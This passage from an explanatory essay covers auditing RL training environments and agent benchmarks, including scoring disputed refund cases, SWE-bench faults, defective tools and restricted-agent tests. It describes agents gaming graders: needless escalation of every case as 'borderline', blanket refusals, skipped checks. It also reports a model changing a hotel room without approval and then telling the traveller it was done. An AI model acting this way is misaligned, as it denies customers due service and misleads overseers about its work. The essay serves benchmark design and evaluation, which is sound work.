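The same ten votes could have a different cause. If the file had no photographs, the managers might be guessing about the wear and could agree once they saw some. If some refused because they misread the delivery date, the split would come from careless labelling and would shrink on a second reading. If the builder had mistakenly pasted two versions of the returns rule into the file, the task would be defective. The case is ambiguous only if the managers still disagree after the builder has supplied the missing records, asked them to check their answers and corrected the file.

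Small panels often miss a dispute. If 60% of all competent managers would give a refund, two chosen at random would agree 52% of the time, and three would be unanimous 28% of the time. A panel of ten is more likely to reveal the dispute but measures it poorly, since a six-to-four vote for a refund is consistent with a true share of managers in favor from about 31% to 83%.

A lone dissenter may have made a mistake. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied labels for hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. They included an item in their set of disputed items only if at least two people disagreed with the majority.

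Even experts often disagree. In HealthBench, a large medical test, physicians judged whether a language model's answer to a health question met a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, although the typical case had only two graders. By HealthBench's own measure, agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and models. A grader that agrees with experts as often as they agree with one another has little room to improve on such labels.

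The splits depended more on the content of the question than on a few harsh or lenient physicians. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the share of split cases by only 0.06 percentage points. For a subset of 8,526 cases, physicians had separately decided as a group which questions involved uncertainty and of what kind. The odds of a split were 2.55 times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased as when it involved no uncertainty. Genuine medical ambiguity left the odds almost unchanged (1.01 times).

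These results support filling gaps in a task before calling it ambiguous. However, the uncertainty labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Attempts to predict disagreement from features of the text did little better than chance, so a program cannot yet replace a panel of experts for flagging disputed cases.

One possible reason medical ambiguity made no difference is that the physicians were judging answers, not choosing treatments. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can agree that a good answer describes both options. Managers might likewise agree on how an agent should handle the worn ear pads while disagreeing on whether to pay. Borgohain and Mariathas did not test this explanation, but it matters for the choice of grader.

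### Scoring a six–four split

A grader that accepts only one outcome would probably accept the majority's choice, a refund. An agent that refuses for the same reason as the four managers would then score 0, the same score it would get for refunding a stranger. Training therefore pushes the agent towards always refunding.

A builder could try to preserve the disagreement by drawing one of the ten managers at random for each rollout. The agent scores 1 if it does what that manager would have done and 0 otherwise, so a refund earns 0.6 on average and a refusal 0.4. If the agent refunds with probability x, its average reward is

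0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x

This is highest when x is 1, meaning the agent always refunds. An agent that copied the managers' proportions by refunding 60% of the time would score 0.52 on average.

The random draw also adds noise. If all eight rollouts end in a refund, the eight drawn managers have a 98% chance of not all agreeing. Identical refunds then get different advantages, and training reinforces whatever wording happened to appear in the rollouts that drew an approving manager. Drawing one manager for the whole group would remove this noise but would still favour refunding.

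To make 0.6 the best answer, the builder has to ask for a probability instead of a decision. Let s be the agent's stated probability that a randomly drawn manager would refund, and let y be 1 if the drawn manager would refund and 0 if not. The reward is

reward = 1 − (s − y)²

If a share p of the managers would refund, the average reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (s − p)²

The term p(1 − p) measures how divided the managers are, and the agent cannot change it. The last term is zero only when s equals p, so the agent does best by stating the true share. A scoring rule with this property is called *proper*. Many plausible rules are not proper, including one that subtracts the distance between s and y instead of its square. The table shows the average reward under each rule when six of the ten managers would refund.

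| Stated probability of a refund | Squared distance | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With the plain distance, the agent earns most by claiming certainty of a refund. With the squared distance, it earns most by answering 0.6, but an answer of 0.5 earns only 0.01 less, and randomness in which vote is drawn can easily hide that difference. A builder who has all ten votes can avoid this randomness by scoring the answer against the recorded share, using the reward 1 − (s − 0.6)². Ni and colleagues used the same squared distance to train small models to predict the share of people who would apply a label.

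An agent that correctly forecasts that six of a shop's ten managers would grant a refund must still decide whether to refund, refuse or do nothing. It should not refund 60% of the time to match the forecast, because two customers with equally worn pads would then get different results by chance. Always refunding treats them alike, and a shop that wants consistency could reasonably choose it, but the shop should then write that choice into its rules. If the choice exists only in a grader, the agent learns to treat a disputed case as settled, and the shop may never find out that four of its managers disagree.

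### Accepting both outcomes

The simplest way to stop penalising a defensible refusal is to accept the decision of either group of managers. The grader gives 1 if the database shows either the correct $80 refund or no refund, and 0 for anything else, such as a refund to the wrong card.

It also lets the agent ignore the question. An agent that never looks at the photographs scores 1, and so does one that sends no reply. If the reward falls slightly with each extra turn, training favours the outcome that takes fewer steps, probably a refusal. As with the late refund, the grader should also check that the agent examined the evidence and gave the customer a true reason.

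Accepting several outcomes can also hide defects. When reviewers disagree about a task, the builder can settle the disagreement by accepting both answers, even if one reviewer misread the file.

### Grading how the agent handles the case

A rubric for conduct gives points for how the agent handles the dispute. In the case of the worn ear pads, the agent might earn points for noting that the rule can be read both ways, avoiding steps it can't undo, and passing the file to a manager. The same rubric works whether the manager refunds or refuses, so the builder does not have to decide which group of experts is right.

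A rubric that rewards reversible steps can still favour the shop over the customer. A refusal is easy to reverse the next day, but the shop may be unable to recover money it has paid, so an agent can meet that criterion by refusing every disputed return "for now". A better reversible step, if the shop's tools allow it, would be a pending refund that a manager can still cancel.

A rubric that requires escalation would fail all ten managers, because each of them made a decision. That is sensible if the agent has less authority than a manager, but the shop's rules should include that limit on its authority. An agent that followed the τ²-Bench limits on transfers exactly could lose points under a rubric that rewarded escalation.

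The obvious way for an agent to game a conduct rubric is to recite it. For example, the agent can call every return "a borderline case" and send it to a manager, even if the headphones are unopened. To prevent this, the builder can pair the disputed case with clear ones, in which the ear pads are untouched or plainly torn, and deduct points for invented doubts and needless escalation.

### Rewarding a forecast of the experts

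A reward based on the distribution of expert judgements trains the agent to recognise how disputed a case is. The shop could then, for example, send a return to a manager when the agent's forecast probability is between 0.3 and 0.7.

An agent can do well without reading the file if all the disputed tasks have similar splits. If the recorded shares all lie between 0.5 and 0.7, an agent that always states 0.6 scores at least 0.99 against them. Adding cases on which every manager agrees makes this strategy less rewarding, because stating 0.6 when the share is 1 earns only 0.84. The agent also learns to predict one particular panel, so if the ten managers all trained under the same supervisor, it will learn that supervisor's habits along with the shop's rules.

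Training on tasks with one right answer may make models worse at predicting how people's judgements will split. Ni and colleagues compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family with ordinary chat models built on the same base models, and asked each to predict how people's labels for an item were divided. On disputed items, the reasoning models came closer to the true split in 18% of comparisons. On a random sample of items, which included many with little or no disagreement, they came closer in 62%. Making them reason for longer did not help. The evidence about RL is indirect, because at four of the five model sizes the reasoning model had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output, and none of the tasks involved tools.

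In 98% of comparisons on the disputed items, asking for the share directly gave a more accurate forecast than sampling ten answers and counting them. If an agent refunds in five of eight rollouts, its builder should not conclude that the agent predicts 63% of managers would refund.

### Testing without training

A builder can also use disputed cases only for evaluation, not for training. Instead of applying a single pass mark, the builder could report that the agent issued a refund in 70% of rollouts, refused in 10% and escalated in 20%, and that it mentioned the conflicting readings in half of them. Managers could then read a sample of the rollouts and judge whether they would accept the agent's conduct.

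Because no reward depends on these cases, RL cannot teach the agent to exploit their grader. Developers can still overfit to the cases by using the results to choose between models or rewrite the agent's instructions. A test can show that an agent treats every disputed case as settled, but it does not train the agent to do better.

### The case for leaving such tasks out

Builders often remove or repair disputed tasks before training. Meituan does this for the search questions it uses to train LongCat. One of its systems picks a little-known subject and writes a question from some of the subject's attributes. If agents searching for the answer find a different one that also fits, the system adds more of the subject's attributes to the question so that only the intended answer fits. For another set, built from linked Wikipedia entries, Meituan kept a question only if the intended answer was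 correct and every other candidate was wrong.

Meituan requires a unique answer here but allows different routes to it. In its tool-use tasks, the grading criteria are meant to accept any sequence of tool calls that completes the task. Its method of repair suits search questions because more attributes of the subject can be added to the question. The equivalent repair for the headphones task would be to add a sentence to the shop's rules saying that slight wear on ear pads counts as ordinary use. The task would then have one right answer, but it would no longer test what the agent does when the rules don't settle a case.

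*Enterprise environments and training AI agents for real-world workflows*, from Snorkel AI, which builds simulated workplaces, describes a different check. The company runs several capable agents on the same task. They may take different steps, but they should reach the same defensible outcome. If they keep reaching different outcomes, experts review the task for missing evidence, contradictory rules, unavailable actions or several valid interpretations. Snorkel wants to keep messy records, policy conflicts and vague user requests in its environments, as long as the agent can find enough evidence to resolve them.

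This check can catch defects with little effort, but agreement between agents does not prove that experts agree. If several models learned from similar data, all of them might refund the worn headphones. The task would then appear to have one correct answer, and a grader that required a refund would penalise any later agent that sided with the four managers. Disagreement between agents is also inconclusive, because one of them may be wrong, so the expert review is needed.

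The strongest reason to leave disputed cases out of training is that a wrong score does more harm than a missing one. If a defensible refusal scores 0, the agent learns to avoid good behaviour, whereas it learns nothing from a skipped task. Disputed cases also cost more, since a builder needs several expert votes for each task instead of one answer. But an agent that trains only on settled cases is never rewarded for noticing an unsettled one. Snorkel AI reports that a model trained in its insurance environment improved on other tool-use tests, but it does not compare training with and without disputed cases, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of excluding them.

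### What the SWE-bench audits found

The history of SWE-bench shows that faulty tasks are hard to remove and that a fault in the grader can easily look like ambiguity. The benchmark gives an agent a bug report from an open-source project and grades the agent's fix with hidden tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the bug report was about a function that ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required the exact text of a warning message that the developers chose in a discussion after the bug was reported.

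To remove such problems, OpenAI asked 93 software developers to review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers per problem. The developers flagged 38.3% for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid fixes. One serious objection was enough to remove a problem, and 68.3% were removed. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the rest. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on this set and 16% on the original. Scores also rose within groups of problems of similar difficulty, which suggests that the filter had removed infeasible problems and not just hard ones.

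The one-objection rule removes a problem whenever reviewers disagree about it. If each reviewer had a 30% chance of objecting to a borderline problem, the rule would remove it 66% of the time. OpenAI accepted losing some sound problems to be more confident in the rest.

Many faulty problems remained anyway. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

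| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require unstated details of the implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check for unstated functions | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

Unstated requirements account for about 75 of the 82 faulty problems. In one, the tests import a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three separate issues that the developers fixed together, but the description includes only one. The 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed. Even so, the 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems.

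Competent engineers could agree that a fix with a differently named function works, and the builder can solve the naming problem by testing what the program does or by stating the required name. In the case of the worn headphones, however, the managers disagree about the outcome itself, so better tests would not settle their dispute about the ear pads.

Models can sometimes solve a task despite a hidden requirement. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required an unmentioned parameter called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Training on such tasks rewards models for remembering or guessing the original developers' choices.

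OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after another audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated these further, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a parallel review with five engineers per task, the count was 249, or 34.1%. The agents could inspect each project's code, which helped them distinguish vague descriptions that nearby code could clarify from those that lacked a requirement.

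Unstated requirements were again a major cause, but some descriptions also contradicted the tests. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions asked for one space and the hidden test expected two. Other tests were too lenient and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered lenient tests the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Unstated requirements were therefore the main fault in at most about 72% of the broken tasks by the engineers' count, or 85% by the agents' count. The true shares are lower because those figures include misleading descriptions.

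The best model had passed 80.3% of these 731 tasks. Even if it had solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers' count. A high pass rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the tasks are sound.

Graders that read the code can recognise some valid fixes that strict tests reject. Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* reports on a language-model judge that the company developed for its own product. The company examined 152 fixes that had failed the benchmark's tests but scored above the average passing fix on the judge's rubric. A language model classed 23% of them as valid solutions with a different design. But about a fifth were mistakes by the judge, which had given high marks to code with broken imports or unfinished parts. Replacing strict tests with such a judge would reward some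 correct fixes that the tests reject, but also some that do not work.

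## How to check that a task set contains these cases and that they are sound

In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, a guest post published by the newsletter Latent Space in June 2026, Auriel W draws on her work on RL for Google's Gemini models. She warns builders that a broken environment adds noise, but also that the model learns the wrong lessons from it and the training run can be ruined.

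One of her examples is a simulated customer database for a sales agent. When the system is busy, a caching bug returns records that are several minutes old. The agent acts sensibly on these records, loses reward, and learns to avoid the correct workflow. In another example, a call times out and the environment returns a default value instead of an error. The agent learns that such calls always succeed at once, so it never learns to retry.

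Auriel W advises builders to fix the environment before they blame the model if the rate of environment failures is above 5%. The figure is a rule of thumb from years of reading rollouts, and no experiment supports it. She also criticises simulated data that is too clean, because a model that never sees typos or missing fields in training fails on real records.

In the headphones refund task, a stale record can train the agent to skip a useful check. The headphones arrived nine days ago, but the cached record lists them as still in transit. In two of eight rollouts, the agent looks up the order, believes the record and tells the customer to wait for delivery. In the other six, it issues the refund without looking up the order. The grader expects a refund, so the two rollouts with a lookup get an advantage of −1.73 each and the other six get +0.58 each. Training then discourages looking up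 orders, and the agent may later refund headphones that never arrived.

Meituan reports that adding tools at random to its automatically built workplaces can leave the tools' databases inconsistent, so that a valid sequence of calls fails and the grader marks a correct solution wrong. Meituan therefore adds a tool only when everything it depends on already has a complete database.

### When a stale reading is a test

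A builder might deliberately inject the same stale reading to teach the agent to check its sources. The test is sound if it meets four conditions.

The environment has to record the fault, so that anyone reading the rollout knows what happened. A correct response must also be possible. In this example, the carrier's tracking page could show the delivery, or the order record could include the time of its last update. The grader must give full marks to an agent that responds correctly, here by checking the tracking page and then issuing the refund. Finally, the fault should resemble one in deployment, such as an order system that lags behind the carrier, because an agent learns nothing useful from a fault that appears only when the simulator runs out of memory.

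On this reading, Auriel W's two complaints do not conflict. She objects to unplanned faults and to data that lacks the faults real systems have. Her 5% limit should then apply only to unplanned failures, so an environment that deliberately disrupts 40% of calls could still meet it.

Under the strict rule proposed by Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, a simplification in a simulated tool is harmless if and only if it is disclosed somewhere the agent can read, so a record in the builder's files is not enough. For example, an airline tool in τ²-Bench fails to release seats, which counts as a defect under this rule because it is mentioned only in a log line that no agent sees.

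Their rule would also count many injected silent corruptions as defects, because a tool that promises the current status returns an old one. A builder could satisfy the rule by stating in the tool's description that results may be an hour old. That makes the test fairer but easier, and real tools often carry no such warning. For a test of cross-checking, it matters more that the agent can find evidence against the false result somewhere.

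### Faults that careful builders miss

Bellibatlu and colleagues compared what 34 tools in four public benchmarks claim to do with what their code does, and confirmed that seven were defective. AgentDojo, which tests agents' resistance to malicious instructions, contains a silent corruption that nobody added on purpose. A car-rental tool repeats the booking's end time in its success message but never saves it.

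MedAgentBench, a simulated medical records system, returns a success message for each change the agent requests but never changes the records. Its developers documented this choice in their paper but not in anything the agent reads. An agent that reread a record to check its work would find its change missing, and training on such a tool could teach it that checking is pointless.

Repeated runs do not expose these defects, because the defects are present in every run. Automated checks can miss them too. Bellibatlu and colleagues planted defects in tools, and their own checker missed most of them.

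Reviewing a task set only before release is not enough. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work at a computer's command line, went through human review, checks by language models and attempts to cheat it before release. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues later found problems in 28 of its 89 tasks (*Benchmarks as Software*, 2026). Their repairs raised some agents' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points and changed agents' rankings by up to three places.

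### Label every task first

An audit should start with a written record for each task that states which of the five kinds of case, if any, the task contains, what the builder changed, what the agent should do, and which outcomes the grader accepts.

Each underspecified request also needs a label saying whether the agent can look up the missing detail or can get it only by asking the user. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of personalised phone assistants, makes this distinction and found that only 60–77% of agents' questions were necessary. Adding a separate clarification phase could raise task success, but it lowered the share of questions that were necessary.

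The builder has to label these cases before running standard checks, which would otherwise remove some of them. For example, the checklist by Zhu and colleagues counts impossible tasks as faulty because even an agent with the ability under test cannot complete them. That is right if a task is impossible by accident, but if it is impossible by design, the builder has to define success as correct stopping before applying the checklist.

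Microsoft's ThinkingBox, a set of 507 simulated business tasks, is a useful example of how to check a task set. Li, Ko and colleagues (*One Success Isn't Reliability*, 2026) removed tasks with broken tools, inconsistent starting records or ambiguous goals, and required every remaining task to have at least one valid completion. Refusing a request can count as a valid completion if the customer is not eligible for it. But this filter would remove a genuinely ambiguous case unless it was labelled for different treatment.

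*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes *BenchGuard*, a system that uses a language model to check a task's instruction, reference solution, grader and environment against one another, then passes the findings to experts. A builder could add the task's label to this check, so that the model would flag a task labelled "impossible" whose grader requires a refund.

Experts still need to review what the software finds. Buchanan and colleagues compared the tasks flagged by their automated audit with those that maintainers eventually repaired. Maintainers repaired about 57% of the flagged tasks, and these made up about 71% of all repaired tasks. Both figures may be too high, because maintainers relied partly on the audit to choose the repairs.

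### Prove that solvable tasks can be solved

A reference solution is a known sequence of actions that completes the task. The builder should run it with the injected failure switched on and confirm that the grader gives it full marks, because a run without the failure shows only that the task can be solved when the tools work. If the refund tool times out on the first call, for example, the reference solution has to include the recovery.

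The builder should repeat this check after release. In Terminal-Bench, 43% of the faulty tasks had problems caused by changes in outside software, services or websites. Language-model auditors often disagreed about which tasks had this fault, so Buchanan and colleagues relied on rerunning the reference solutions instead.

They also set time and memory limits with a margin, typically at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader needed. The margin matters for recovery tasks because waiting, retrying and checking take time. If the limit is based on a run without failures, an agent may run out of time halfway through a sound recovery. Even after the repairs to Terminal-Bench, timeouts accounted for more than half of the failed attempts.

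A reference solution shows that the task can be solved, but its author may know things the agent cannot discover. The builder should therefore ask a person who has not seen the solution to attempt the task with only the agent's tools and information. If that person fails, the task may be missing evidence the agent needs.

A blind attempt by another agent costs less than one by a person. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that shop and search online for someone wearing smart glasses. During construction, an independent coding agent recorded its own solution before it saw the proposed answers, and people settled the remaining questions. Two reviewers later examined 40 tasks, and both accepted 90% of them. An agent's blind solution is weaker evidence than a person's if the agent tends to miss the same problems as the model that wrote the task.

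### Prove that impossible tasks are impossible

To show that a task is impossible, the auditor has to work backwards from the goal, because a failed attempt may only mean that the person or agent missed a way to do it. For the ninety-day refund, that means listing every tool that could record a refund in the database and showing that either the tool blocks this refund or the shop's rules forbid using that tool. The auditor also has to check the rules for exceptions. If they allow late refunds for faulty goods and the customer mentions that her headphones crackle, the refund may be possible.

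The auditor should test forbidden tool calls as well as read the tools' descriptions. In τ²-Bench, the description of a mobile-data tool requires an active phone line. When Bellibatlu and colleagues called the tool on a suspended line, it added 40 GB of data and an $80 bill, because the check that should have blocked the call was disabled. The benchmark's reference solutions never trigger this fault, so its effect on published scores is unknown. But when the researchers built test cases around it, the grader rewarded the forbidden top-up and failed a repaired version of the tool.

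An impossible refund can be a good test even if the refund tool would issue it, as long as the grader catches the violation. The agent also has to be able to discover that the task is impossible. *AgentAbstain* (2026) requires agents to find this out by using their tools, whereas in some earlier tests they had to judge it in advance from a list of tools. For the agent to discover it in the shop, the order record has to show the delivery date, so a reviewer should confirm that it does.

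The auditor should class a task as impossible only after proving that there is no way to complete it. To prove that a case is genuinely ambiguous, the auditor needs a panel of experts who still disagree after seeing the full file.

### Read the failures and the successes

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 rollouts that five public benchmarks had scored as failures. For each one, they first decided whether the agent, the grader or the task was at fault, or the evidence was unclear. They asked what the agent had done wrong only if it was at fault. This order keeps an environment's faults from being counted as the agent's.

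Reviewers judged that 15.3% of the failed rollouts had been wrongly marked as failures. The grader had rejected a valid result in 10.7%, and the task was broken in 4.7%. One task asked for the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery. An auditor must distinguish accidentally impossible tasks like this one from deliberate refusal cases.

Reading rollouts takes human effort. Two language models disagreed about the verdict or the type of fault in 74 of the 150 rollouts. Two groups of people then labelled all 74, plus 30 on which the models had agreed. Neither group saw the models' labels or the other group's.

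Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so they could not find undeserved passes, which may be common. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas in which 27–78% of reported successes reached the correct final state but broke the required procedure. An auditor should therefore read successful rollouts too.

As with duplicate payments, an agent's closing message can hide a violation. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a hotel where a room change needs a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts and told the traveller it was done. ThinkingBox caught the violation because it checks the records.

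For each rollout, the reader should note whether the planned case occurred, what evidence the agent saw, how it responded and whether the score was right. Each type of behaviour noted needs a definition. Huang and colleagues, for instance, count a question only if the agent explicitly asks the user for information or permission. They do not count doubts in the agent's private reasoning or plans to search for the answer.

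### Compare the faults with real ones

Deployment logs show whether the injected faults resemble real ones. Aident AI's *What 4,187 Production AI Agent Tool Calls Reveal* reports that 910 of 4,187 actions (about 22%) on its platform failed over 13 days in August 2026. These are a vendor's figures for its own customers and 32 connected services, so another company's rate could be very different. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* adds that changes to a model or its instructions can shift failure rates without an obvious change to the code, so a builder should compare the injected faults with the logs again after such changes.

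The auditor should compare the task set with the logs to see whether the same tools fail, return the same messages and stay faulty for as long. The frequencies of faults need not match. A test may need far more failures than a real shop has to measure recovery precisely, and a rare fault that pays customers twice may deserve more tasks than a common one that causes a delay of a few seconds. But a builder who wants to predict overall performance should weight the results by the frequencies in the logs.

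### Remove one ability at a time

A reference solution shows that the right response is enough to pass a task, but not that it is necessary. Suppose the customer has bought two pairs of headphones, but the order history always shows that she has returned one. An agent can then pass without asking which pair she means, even if the builder has labelled the task "needs a question".

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) agree with Zhu and colleagues that success should require the ability being tested. To check this, a builder can restrict what the agent can do, keep everything else the same and run the evaluation again. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same method for the parts of an agent system, except that the builder removes one component instead of restricting the agent.

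| Restricted agent | How to impose the restriction | Where it should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Never retries | The software blocks a second attempt at any failed call | Temporary tool failures |
| Never asks | The customer accepts every proposal and answers every question with "use your judgement" | Requests that need a question |
| Never stops | The software rejects refusals and transfers, and tells the agent to continue | Impossible tasks |
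| Always stops | A script refuses every request at once | All tasks, if the grader requires a true reason for stopping |

If barring an agent from asking questions does not lower its score on the tasks labelled as needing one, those tasks do not measure asking. This comparison works only if the agent asks when allowed to, because the ban has no effect on a model that never asks. A safer comparison is to measure how much better the unrestricted agent does with the complete request than the barred agent does with the incomplete one.

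Lucky guesses can also hide the effect. With two pairs to choose from, the barred agent would be right about half the time. The builder can run each task twice, once where the customer means the black pair and once where the customer means the silver pair. An agent that always picks silver then passes only one version.

The restricted agent may sometimes do better. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) compared attempts in which the agent asked a question with attempts at the same tasks in which it didn't. Asking went with better results for four models and worse results for five. In one typical failure, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. A result like this is a reason to repair the simulated user before concluding that the agent should ask less.

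If the agent that never retries does worse than the ordinary agent on tasks labelled clean, either the tools are failing on those tasks without the builder's knowledge or the ordinary agent is correcting its own errors. Reading a few rollouts should show which.

Researchers have already used parts of this test. Zhu and colleagues found a weak grader in τ-bench by running an agent that does nothing, which is a version of the agent that always stops. Trinh and colleagues accepted a task into HiL-Bench only if agents that could not ask rarely passed it. Chen, Yi and colleagues checked whether each EgoUseBench task could be solved without the video or later information it was meant to require. If it could, they rewrote the request or chose other material instead of rejecting the valid answer. However, using all four restricted agents in one audit is a proposal, and the agent that never retries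 and the agent that never stops have not been tested as audit tools.

### How many rollouts are enough

If an auditor reads 50 randomly chosen rollouts and finds no tool failures, the true rate could still be near 6%. If 5.8% of all rollouts contained a tool failure, a random sample of 50 would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.942^50). This upper limit on the true rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of rollouts read.

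The same arithmetic applies to Auriel W's limit. Showing with 95% confidence that the environment failure rate is below 5% takes 59 rollouts without such a failure, so 50 are not quite enough. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures from one of their five benchmarks, which is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 12%.

For a recovery rate p measured on n independent rollouts, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly

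1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a recovery rate of 50%, this margin is 18 percentage points for 30 rollouts and 5 points for 400. Only rollouts that contain an error count towards n. If errors occur in one rollout in ten, the builder needs about 4,000 rollouts to get 400 that count. This is a practical reason to inject failures. Comparing two agents takes more data, because even with 400 rollouts containing errors for each agent, the margin on the difference between them is about 7 points.

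Repeated attempts at the same task add less information than attempts at new ones, because an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again. Li, Ko and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times, for 10,140 rollouts per model. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of them. The standard error would have been about 0.5 points if all the rollouts had been independent, but the researchers resampled whole tasks and got 1.9 points. The 10,140 rollouts therefore gave only about as much precision as 610 independent ones. A builder with a fixed budget should usually add tasks before adding attempts.

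### Auditing 200 refund tasks

The table shows an invented audit of 200 refund tasks. A "confirmed" task is sound and tests the case it is labelled as. The success rates cover only confirmed tasks, except in the row for requests that need a question. The audit confirmed none of the 24 tasks with that label, so the rate in that row covers all 24.

| Kind of case | Labelled | Confirmed | Ordinary agent | Restricted agent |
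|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success path | 80 | 76 | 91% | 0% (always stops) |
| Tool failure | 40 | 31 | 68% | 22% (never retries) |
| Agent's own mistake | 20 | 17 | 40% | 0% (never reverses a change) |
| Impossible | 24 | 18 | 60% | 0% (never stops) |
| Underspecified, needs a question | 24 | 0 | 88% | 88% (never asks) |
| Genuinely ambiguous | 12 | 5 | No pass mark | Not run |
| Total | 200 | 147 | | |

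The auditor rejects four clean tasks because the grader requires the refund to go to an old card. In five of the tool-failure tasks, a tool returns a stale reading and the agent can see nothing that contradicts it, so no correct response exists. In four others, the fault affects a tool that the agent doesn't need to succeed, so they are clean tasks with the wrong label. The agent that never retries still passes 22% of the confirmed tool-failure tasks by switching to another tool.

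Three of the repair tasks require the agent to recover money that the shop can no longer get back. In six "impossible" tasks, the customer says her headphones are faulty, and the shop's rules allow a late refund in that case. Seven of the disputes between managers end once the managers see the photographs.

The largest error is in the 24 requests meant to require a clarifying question. All of them passed the reference-solution and blind-attempt checks, but the agent barred from asking questions did as well as the ordinary one because the order history always showed which pair the customer meant. These tasks are sound, but they test whether an agent looks things up. No task in the set tests whether an agent asks when it needs to, although 12% are labelled as doing so.

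The agent that always stops passes 13 of the 18 confirmed impossible tasks, because the grader for those 13 checks only that no refund has gone through. The tasks are correctly labelled impossible, but the builder has to fix their grader before using them for training.

Suppose a new version of the agent scores 97% on the clean tasks, up from 91%, but 40% on the impossible ones, down from 60%, and its other scores stay the same. Its average over the 142 confirmed tasks with a pass mark rises from 75.9% to 76.6%. Someone who saw only the average would prefer the new version, although it mishandles impossible refunds more often.

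Reporting each kind of case separately would reveal the decline and let a shop weight the results by how often each kind occurs in its own logs. Each result should include its number of tasks, since some groups are small. The 40% on repairs, for example, comes from 17 tasks. If repeated attempts at each task usually end the same way, that figure's margin of error is about 23 points, however many times the builder runs the tasks.
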